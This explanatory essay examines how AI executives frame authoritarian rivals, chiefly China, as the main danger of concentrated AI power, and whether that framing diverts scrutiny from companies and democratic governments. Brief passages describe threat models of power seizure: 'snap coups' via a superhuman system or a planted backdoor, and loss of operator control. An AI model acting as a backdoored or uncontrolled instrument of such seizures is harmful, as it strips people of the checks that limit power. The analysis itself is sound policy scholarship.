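# How AI company leaders present authoritarian rivals as the main danger of concentrated AI power

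## What is the argument, and what would it mean for it to redirect concern?

The rival-state argument is the claim that the main danger of concentrated power from artificial intelligence (AI) is that an authoritarian state will take the lead in the technology, so democracies must lead instead. Executives of the American companies that build the most capable AI systems often make this argument in essays, policy papers and newspaper columns. The rival they usually have in mind is the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China. Critics answer that the argument draws attention away from the possibility that the companies themselves or democratic governments could abuse AI.

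### Frontier developers, compute and export controls

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California's transparency law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

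Those operations run on compute, the advanced chips and data centres that developers need to train AI models and run them for customers. For over a decade, models have improved predictably as developers used more compute to train them. American companies design the best chips, and a few firms in allied countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands make the chips and the chip-making machines. Export controls, government limits on selling those chips and tools to named countries, take advantage of this hold on the supply. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats compute as the most important ingredient of AI and the controls as a main reason for the American lead.

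According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have two ways around the controls. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese firm can rent restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on an American model's outputs to copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic estimates that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

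### Why AI might concentrate power

Every ruler depends on soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to process arrests, and workers to produce the goods that pay for it all. Any of them can refuse, go slow, leak or strike, and if enough do, the ruler backs down or falls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this dependence on people limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose the chance to refuse it. Mowshowitz extends the point to democracies, where citizens lose much of the leverage behind their votes once an army and an economy can run without most of them.

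The argument concerns what *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls powerful AI, not present chatbots, which could not replace a state's workforce. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Nobody would have to recruit the copies or win them over, because if the system stays under control, every copy takes orders from whoever runs the data centre.

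AI-enabled power concentration means that AI gives a few people or one organisation control over others that existing checks cannot undo. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI dangers, classes it as a systemic risk, which can emerge from the way AI spreads through an economy even if no single actor intends it. The rival-state argument is mostly about an identifiable enemy deliberately seizing power, so it applies poorly to this slower kind of concentration.

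### Three possible holders of dangerous power

An autocratic rival could hold concentrated AI power, but so could an AI company or a democratic government that turned AI on its own people. The technology itself does little to determine which of them would hold it.

Suppose a company trains a model to catch fraud rings. The model uses bulk records of payments, phone locations and messages to identify who is coordinating with whom and predict what they will do next. The security ministry of an autocracy steals a copy and uses it to list the people most likely to organise a protest, and the police visit them a week before the protest would have happened. In a democracy, an interior ministry buys location data from commercial brokers and uses the same model to identify journalists' sources and the opposition's most effective volunteers. The company itself runs the model on legislators and their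 staff to learn which of them will back a bill to restrict it and what would change their minds.

The three cases involve the same model but differ in who gives the instructions and who could stop them. In the autocracy, perhaps nobody could. A court or an election might stop the interior ministry if someone found out. The company answers to its board, its investors and whatever regulator has authority over it, but possibly none of them has thought to look.

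The invented case is also close to what developers themselves describe. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that current US law allows the authorities to buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He also says that companies could seize power, and cites the East India Company, a trading firm that took on some of the qualities of a state.

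The categories also overlap. A company may build surveillance tools for a ministry, or a faction inside a government may take over a company's model. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superhuman system overturns the political order around it. An engineer who had planted a hidden backdoor or an outside hacker could do this. A democratic country might therefore win the contest and still stop being a democracy.

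### The argument, step by step

Stripped of its rhetoric, the rival-state argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will confer decisive power on whoever leads in it.
2. An autocracy would use that power worst.
3. An autocracy may get it first.
4. Therefore democracies must lead, which in practice means that US firms must lead.

Premise 1 has a strong and a weak version. The strong one is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI systems eventually take over most of the work of AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead widens. The leader applies these systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. Any of these steps could fail, and no country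 gains the advantage if the operators lose control of their systems.

Anthropic's own paper is more cautious on this point. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. Even this weaker version can be alarming, as when Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But the difference matters for policy, because a country in an ongoing contest can accept some delay for the sake of safety, whereas almost any delay is intolerable if a few months' lead decides the outcome permanently.

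Premise 2 combines two fears, that an autocracy would use AI to crush its own people and that it would use AI to dominate other countries. The forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* distinguishes them, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and that a foreign threat should be judged by whether the country is aggressive beyond its borders. A government that is brutal at home can still be cautious abroad. Even if an autocracy would use AI badly, the premise also requires that the other possible holders of AI power be less dangerous, by enough to matter.

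The third premise is modest, since it is only a claim about what "may" happen. Anthropic bases it on its view that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier. If the first two premises are right about the stakes, even a fairly small chance of a Chinese lead would justify a good deal of effort, so the argument depends mostly on those two.

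The conclusion depends on two further unstated steps. The first goes from "an autocracy must not lead" to "democracies must lead", which ignores the possibility that both sides agree to hold back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out such alternatives in a 2024 newspaper column, writing "There is no third option", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. The second step goes from democracies to American firms, although a publicly run project or a laboratory in an allied country would satisfy the premises just as well. Anthropic's paper recommends a future in which a small number of companies, all based in the United States, lead at the frontier. That outcome is safe only if someone can restrain those companies and the government they work alongside, and none of the three premises establishes that anyone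 can.

Developers have a serious answer to the charge that this argument is simply a licence to race. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck contest is the worst setting for safety, because companies on both sides would rush out their models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It says a comfortable lead would allow more time and give the United States more influence when it talks to China about safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build AI may simply place it in authoritarian hands, but that building it too fast is reckless. It proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still want tight rules on American companies, though the argument may not build support for such rules once it enters politics.

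### Displacement of scrutiny, and four tests for it

Displacement of scrutiny occurs when putting the foreign threat first reduces the attention or weakens the rules that companies or democratic governments would otherwise have faced. This accusation is easier to make than to prove, so it helps to break it into questions with checkable answers.

1. **Naming.** Does a text name companies and democratic governments as possible abusers?
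2. **Remedies.** Are the remedies for them as concrete as those for the rival?
3. **Use against rules.** Does anyone cite the rival against particular rules on companies?
4. **Effect.** Did attention or rules weaken as a result?

Anthropic's May 2026 paper names the CCP as an abuser throughout, but never a company or a democratic government. Amodei's essay in June, about a month later, names both. In January, he had already called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. A paper about competition with China need not cover every danger, so one omission proves little. A pattern of omissions in the documents a company puts before legislators would be better evidence that the argument redirects concern.

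The remedies test can detect a subtler problem, in which an author names a danger but proposes almost nothing to address it. In the June essay, Amodei proposes specific measures against the rival, calling for wider and tighter export controls and naming two pending bills. He is also specific about preventing abuse by democratic governments, and his measures include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk purchases of personal data. For companies, he proposes mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model, but limits that power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The list does not include a company using its models to gain political power. To address that danger, Amodei proposes more separation of power inside AI companies, cites Anthropic's own independent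 trust as an example, and encourages the industry to explore mechanisms that go further.

Citing a rival counts as use against rules only if the claim targets a specific measure. "This reporting duty would hand China the lead" meets that test, but "We must stay ahead of China" is too general. The person citing the rival need not be the person who made it prominent. For example, four months after Anthropic's paper, Leavy (2026) responded to Amodei's pacing plan with an opinion piece titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

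Effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Bills fail over cost, disputes between state and federal government, or lobbying that has nothing to do with China. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident, does not mention anyone gaining unchecked power, and expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This looks like the gap critics worry about, but the legislature's stated findings do not mention a foreign rival, so the gap alone is not evidence that fear of one caused it. It would be much stronger evidence if a bill's sponsors weakened a draft and gave China as the reason.

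### Why truth and self-interest are separate questions

The four tests apply whether or not the rival-state argument is true. Legislators have limited time, and a well-founded warning about smuggled chips can fill a session in which they might also have dealt with domestic surveillance. Anthropic says that governments in a close race could also become reluctant to regulate "for fear of falling behind", which would reduce scrutiny more directly. Stronger evidence of the threat would increase that reluctance, so a true claim could displace more scrutiny than a poorly supported one.

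Self-interest does not make a claim false either. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chips and model access it wants to restrict, and The Decoder reports critics' accusation that the company stokes fear to limit competition. That interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't gain from the conclusion, but it isn't evidence of how many chips China has or what the CCP would do with a lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) separates the company's motives from its argument. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and still objects to letting the industry police itself.

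## Where did the argument come from?

The argument about authoritarian rivals grew out of a narrower worry about industrial competition. When American technology executives began warning in 2017 that China could overtake the United States in AI, they spoke in public mainly about markets, research funding and talent. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the fear spread through Washington that an autocracy could use a lead in AI to permanently dominate everyone else.

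### China's 2017 plan and Schmidt's warning

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated it into English within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, Chinese AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, and some Chinese technologies and applications were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

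Americans who took the plan as a challenge had some reason to. It describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says China should build a first-mover advantage. It also says AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" is irreplaceable for keeping society stable. But the plan also says that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

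Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, brought the plan to a wider American audience that November in a talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Schmidt (2017), in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He attributed these dates to the Chinese government, though people often treat them as his own forecast. When someone in the audience asked for his own view of the next five years, he said the American lead would continue while China caught up very quickly, so that the two would "possibly" be level at the end. He found it hard to see how China could be ahead by then.

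Some publications reported stronger claims than their sources had made. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) attributed the Chinese government's timetable to Schmidt in its headline, although the article quoted his milder estimate. A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) described the government's plan as announcing that China would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the plan had set that goal only for some technologies.

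The predictions for 2020 and 2025 were wrong. In March 2021 Schmidt still thought that "we are ahead but that they are catching up", as Defense One (2021) reported. His own guess that China would reach parity by about 2022 was also too early. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates the collapse of confidence in American leadership to January 2025, when news spread that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a language model to rival the best American ones. The model did not surpass them, and Anthropic's 2026 paper on competition with China still describes an American lead. The prediction for 2030 cannot be judged yet. Schmidt was right that China would close much of the gap, but the headline attributed a stronger claim to him.

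Schmidt's requests in 2017 were fairly modest. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the United States into founding NASA, and called for a national strategy, more basic research and easier immigration. He said openly that he wanted Iranian computer scientists working for Alphabet and Google. These policies would have helped his company but would not have shielded it from regulators.

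### Altman's pitch and Zuckerberg's testimony

Sam Altman reportedly made a much more alarming claim in private. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in a *New Yorker* investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered on 6 April. According to Futurism's summary, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Altman said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things."

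According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, the *New Yorker* reported that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and that one official who looked into the matter concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement of Altman's motive, published nine years after the first meetings, and the agencies could have missed a secret programme. But Altman seems to have given the officials nothing they could check. If the account is right, he was already presenting human-level AI as something a rival state might reach first, and a single American company as the answer.

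Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, raised Chinese competition a year later, when he testified to the Senate on 10 April 2018. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch warned against overregulation and asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the official congressional record, Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain plainly how they use data and give users full control over what they share. He then said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans must still be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

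Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, treats this testimony as an early attempt to head off oversight. The transcript supports a milder reading. Zuckerberg accepted a consent requirement in the same answer and did not name a bill he wanted stopped. Later in the hearing he promised to apply European-style consent controls for face recognition worldwide. He also described a commercial rival and said nothing about what the Chinese state might do with the technology. The charge that he used China to deflect scrutiny better fits another exchange, in which Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful and Zuckerberg pointed to the rise of Chinese companies, according to Wccftech's *Key Highlights From Zuckerberg's Testimony*. By 2020 some legislators were themselves linking the power of American companies to competition with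 China. Vanian (2020) quoted Congressman Will Hurd, who doubted that breaking up American companies would help the country out-compete China.

### Who spoke of a race, and who objected

These examples could be unrepresentative, since a historian looking for self-serving remarks will find some. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more systematic. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for the "competition frame", which they defined as any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted. They then classified each use by its purpose: explaining the state of the world, motivating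 a change in it, or criticising the frame itself.

Most uses of the frame were explanatory. Among Americans, people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense most often used it to motivate action. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often, so the habit was not limited to Americans worried about China. The frame's share of AI articles also peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. People were already talking about a race, and the plan seems to have given them a more definite rival.

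The result fits the suspicion that people who wanted money or policy changes found the race useful, but the frame is much broader than the rival-state argument. A remark about two companies fighting over engineers counts the same as a warning about the CCP, so we can't use the study to estimate how often anyone used China in particular to deflect attention from American firms.

A larger follow-up has the same difficulty. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any of the three alternatives they tested: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Its most frequent source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, with 380 occurrences. Many of those releases may have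 concerned ordinary business rivalry, because the search counted any mention of AI close to words such as "battle" or "competition", so the figure doesn't establish that companies were promoting the frame directly. Over 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames.

Some specialists rejected the idea of an AI race early on. Perhaps the best known objection is *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary first published in *Foreign Policy*. Pascal and Hwang called the arms race frame "both wrong and counterproductive". They argued that machine learning is a set of statistical methods with uses ranging from recognising objects in photographs to composing music, so it is unclear what a country would be racing towards or how it would know it had won. They also expected AI to improve existing weapons only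 gradually for the foreseeable future.

Pascal and Hwang described China's surveillance as an abuse of human rights and considered American leadership in AI essential. They still objected that a race leaves little room for things both countries need, such as talks about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. But their case depended a good deal on what AI was like in 2019, and it is harder to make against someone who expects a single system to outperform people at almost everything.

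### The 2021 commission

The argument gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Schmidt, who had left Google by then, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. NSCAI's list of 15 members also includes Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, alongside university researchers and former officials.

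All four of those companies sell cloud computing, and the commission was about to recommend that the government spend far more on AI. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, their introduction to that report, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" that was sharpening its rivalry with China. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, a new White House council on technology and an academy to train digital specialists for government. The full report also called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer. It opposed a complete break with China. South China Morning Post's *US must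 face artificial intelligence competition from China* quoted its warning that severing research and business ties could be costly for Americans.

The letter also made a moral argument that Schmidt had not stressed in 2017. It described AI as a "values competition" and China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent for anyone who cares about individual liberty. This is the second premise of the rival-state argument, that an autocracy would make the worst use of AI power. After the letter, this premise regularly accompanied requests that had earlier been based on jobs and national strength.

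Schmidt and Work also considered American companies, and worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. They proposed widening access through more public research money and shared cloud computing. That could help a university laboratory compete with Google, but it would not stop a company that already had a dominant system from misusing it.

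### From market share to decisive advantage

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed its first wave of export controls on advanced chips, and ChatGPT followed a month later. Williams treats the two events as the start of a new era of competition. ChatGPT cannot have caused the controls, since they came first. Transformer attributes them partly to existing concern about AGI among officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had sat on Schmidt's commission and earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

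That concern spread after ChatGPT's release. According to Transformer, policy circles in Washington took up the ideas that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. These ideas provided an answer to Pascal and Hwang's earlier question about what the race was towards.

Delay seemed more dangerous once the prize was recursive self-improvement instead of market share. Suppose American privacy rules hold up face-recognition companies for a year, and a Chinese firm takes half the world market in the meantime. The American companies lose a lot of money, but they can come back later with a better product. A country that starts recursive self-improvement a year late may never catch up, so even a three-month safety test can look like a risk to national survival.

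The winner of the contest Schmidt described in 2017 would have been extremely rich, but an American company that won the larger prize, a decisive strategic advantage, could defy its own government.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, warned about China without relying on AGI. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In a passage reproduced on buchman.co.il, he argues that the CCP will spread its AI wherever it runs 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies popular apps such as TikTok. He describes a Chinese system of control that other countries adopt piece by piece, with no sudden breakthrough.

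Andreessen did see one danger in large AI companies. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reported his warning that they might use mistaken claims about AI risk to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. His solution was to let companies of every size build as aggressively as they could. Biden's officials cited China to justify limits on chip sales, whereas Andreessen cited it to argue for leaving AI developers alone. In July 2023, Mollman (2023) reported Andreessen's frank observation that conversations about AI policy in Washington go differently once someone brings up China.

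## What do the leaders of OpenAI and other technology firms say the danger is?

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the best-known version of the rival-state argument in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that control of AI's future would go either to the United States and its allies, who would spread the technology and its benefits, or to authoritarian "nations or movements" that would use it to expand their power. By 2026 he was warning much more about a handful of companies controlling AI, though OpenAI had not dropped the older argument. Executives at Scale AI, Palantir and Nvidia have also used the rivalry with China to justify requests, some of which contradict each other.

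### Altman's 2024 column

Altman predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would find new ways to spy on their citizens, build cyberweapons, and force American companies to share user data. Autocracies already spy on their citizens and attack foreign networks, so the first two predictions are reasonable. The prediction about user data is weaker, because Altman did not explain how a lead in AI would give a foreign government that power over American companies.

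He described American companies as possible victims of these governments and as the reason the United States was ahead. He never mentioned that a company or a democratic government might itself abuse AI, so the column fails the naming test. He then asked the government and the industry for four things.

Altman first asked for better security around data centres, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would benefit the public, since a hostile state could steal a model and use it against them, and it would give OpenAI the government's help in protecting its most valuable property. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reported that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found it ironic that Altman was worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people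 who created it.

Next he asked for many more data centres and power plants, which the government and private companies would build together. He expected this to create jobs across the country. It would also give OpenAI more of the compute it needs to train models and serve customers.

Altman's third request was for a "commercial diplomacy policy". He wanted clarity about how the United States would apply export controls, and about which chips, data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad. GZERO Media read this as a call for additional controls, but clearer rules might be stricter or looser. Either way, they would help a company that wanted to build in other countries.

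The last request has the least obvious benefit for OpenAI. Altman wanted new international bodies to set norms for AI, and suggested modeling them on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. An AI inspectorate could restrain OpenAI, although he offered it only as one possibility. He also wrote that setting norms would require dialogue with China. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is "no third option", because agreeing on norms with China would be an alternative to one side simply winning.

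Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion". A national champion is a large domestic firm that a government favours or protects because it considers the firm important to national strength. Bade added that every emerging technology sector makes this pitch, hoping for subsidies. His description fits the requests for security and infrastructure well, but not the request for international norms.

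### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration 15 pages of proposals for a national AI Action Plan. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the plan could ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Yi-Ling Liu, writing in Transformer, counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI had invoked it in every proposal.

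Liu's count is fair, but some proposals are much more closely connected to China than others. The connection is closest on export controls. OpenAI wanted to keep a federal system that sorted countries into three tiers, with China and its few allies in the bottom tier and cut off from American AI. It also suggested banning the sale of more kinds of chip to China.

On copyright, Lehane argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked. If American companies could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, then "the race for AI is effectively over". Access to data matters for training, but Lehane was predicting total defeat from one legal disadvantage. In the same document, he said the United States leads in AI and attracts a great deal of investment, although he called the lead narrow and shrinking and credited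 fair use for much of the investment.

Of OpenAI's proposals, the one on state laws affects the company's own power most directly. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that China benefits when American companies have to comply with them, because states can enforce such laws more easily against domestic firms. OpenAI asked instead for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. The submission's example of such rules was California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing. A rule that binds only one competitor can slow it down, but Lehane did not estimate how much delay any of the 781 bills would cause, so a reader cannot tell whether the American lead would shrink by months or by too little to notice.

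OpenAI linked its infrastructure proposals to China by warning that investors' money would otherwise flow to CCP-backed projects. It asked for tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and possibly a national security waiver from environmental review. The link to China is weakest in the proposal for federal agencies to adopt AI faster. The summary mentions China's targets for adoption, but the detailed recommendations are about procurement and security accreditation and do not mention China.

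The submission does better than Altman's column on the naming test because one of its democratic principles is to prevent governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", which could apply to the US government as well as China's. But it does not name companies as a danger. Lehane wrote that people's freedom to benefit from AI needs protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Someone worried about corporate power would see some of those laws as protection against companies.

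OpenAI's proposed remedies are also lopsided. Against China, it proposed chip bans, a global ban on Huawei's AI chips and security conditions for foreign data centres. It proposed nothing comparable to stop the American government from amassing power, even though it wanted national security agencies to have custom models trained on classified data. OpenAI put this document before policymakers, so the omission is better evidence that scrutiny was diverted to China than anything in the column, although it does not establish that officials paid less attention to OpenAI as a result.

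### Selling democratic AI abroad

Two months later OpenAI used the same argument for a sales programme, OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and provides a version of ChatGPT for their citizens. OpenAI (2025) said it would start with ten projects and offered partners an alternative to authoritarian AI "that would deploy it to consolidate power". Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) also gave a commercial reason, that OpenAI needed to expand globally for its huge investments to pay off.

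OpenAI defined democratic AI by three examples, none of which mentions elections: people can choose how they use and direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. The March submission had been similarly flexible, since a country could reach the top tier by committing to use AI to promote its citizens' freedoms and by keeping American chips out of the wrong hands.

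This flexibility mattered later in May 2025, when OpenAI announced its first partnership under the programme, a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies. A year later OpenAI (2026) welcomed Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, to the programme's education branch.

The best defence of such partnerships is that these governments will buy AI from somebody, and an American supplier can attach conditions that a Chinese one would not. That may well be right, but "democratic" then describes where the AI comes from more than how the customer governs. The condition that would protect people in Abu Dhabi is that a government must not use AI to amass control. OpenAI's launch announcement did not say what the company would do if a partner broke that condition.

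### Altman's new warning in 2026

OpenAI was still making the older argument in February 2026, in a letter to the House committee on competition with the CCP. The letter's title, which Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited in his testimony, refers to "American-Led, Democratic AI". According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the letter of using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

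In April, however, Altman (2026) offered the public a different choice in *Our principles*. Power would either be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any person) or be decentralised among people. He did not mention China or authoritarian states. He acknowledged that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and said it deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny". His statement easily passes the naming test and names his own company.

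The main remedy Altman proposed was to give as many people as possible access to AI. Broad access has real benefits, since a capable model lets a small business or a campaign group do things that only large organisations could afford before. But it is a poor check on the supplier, because customers can use a model without having any say over how the company trains it, what it charges, or what it does with stronger models that it keeps to itself. According to OpenAI, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by May 2026. Altman's account treats such wide use as decentralisation, but it also means that a great many people depend on one company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* made the related criticism that he did not offer many competing providers as an alternative.

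Altman also wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, should determine key decisions about AI. In April he did not explain how, but he became more specific over the summer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had talked to the White House about tools for pacing AI development, and that he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control them. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026) reported that in September he said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its own staff. These measures would put some real limits on a developer, but they deal mainly with unsafe models and would do less to stop a company from using a well-behaved model to gain political influence.

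Dean Ball, who writes for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, has given the most thorough treatment of the problem from inside the company. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) called concentrated power the largest long-run AI risk. Like Amodei, he argued that AI could end rulers' dependence on their people's cooperation. He applied the point to every state, including the United States, and warned that people could lose their power even while they still voted. He also wrote that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy. His remedies are still broad principles, such as making high-stakes actions by AI systems traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Ball was giving his own views, which OpenAI has not adopted as policy.

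### Safety as the new threat to freedom

During the autumn, Altman increasingly blamed concentrated power on people who were too worried about safety. In August he had told the podcaster David Senra that some people were so nervous about losing control of AI that they would trade away a lot of liberty. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) took this as a veiled reference to Amodei. In October, Altman told Politico that some people wanted a single laboratory to hold AI and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off", as Stanciuc reported.

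The argument behind this is sound. Licences and tests cost money, and a giant company can pay for them more easily than a start-up, so strict rules could leave only a few firms in the market. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, Altman therefore accepts testing for the most advanced models but opposes licences for models a generation or two behind them. In reply, Anthropic told Politico that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models. If so, the two companies disagree less about which models to regulate than Altman's contrast suggests.

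Altman's new account of who might monopolise AI still suits OpenAI. In 2024 he warned about foreign governments and wanted American companies to build more. In 2026 he was often warning about cautious competitors, and his remedy was for OpenAI to distribute its products more widely. He could be right both times, but neither argument puts much pressure on OpenAI to limit itself beyond safety testing.

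The rivalry with China also continued. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive who warned in July of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Within days, OpenAI signed an open letter, organised by Nvidia's chief executive, in support of open models. Also in July, Stan wrote in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026) that Altman still framed the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian governments.

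OpenAI's 2025 submission supported strict chip controls on China, but by October 2026 Altman considered such controls a relic of Cold War thinking, Huxiu reported. He argued that governments were treating chips like centrifuges for enriching uranium, even though a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable. He still wanted the United States to have the strongest models and the most compute, but said Americans should not be the only ones to benefit.

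### Defence contractors, an investor and a chip-maker

Other technology executives have described the rivalry more bluntly than Altman, often while selling to the government. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to Transformer, Scale AI and the data company Palantir both pushed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

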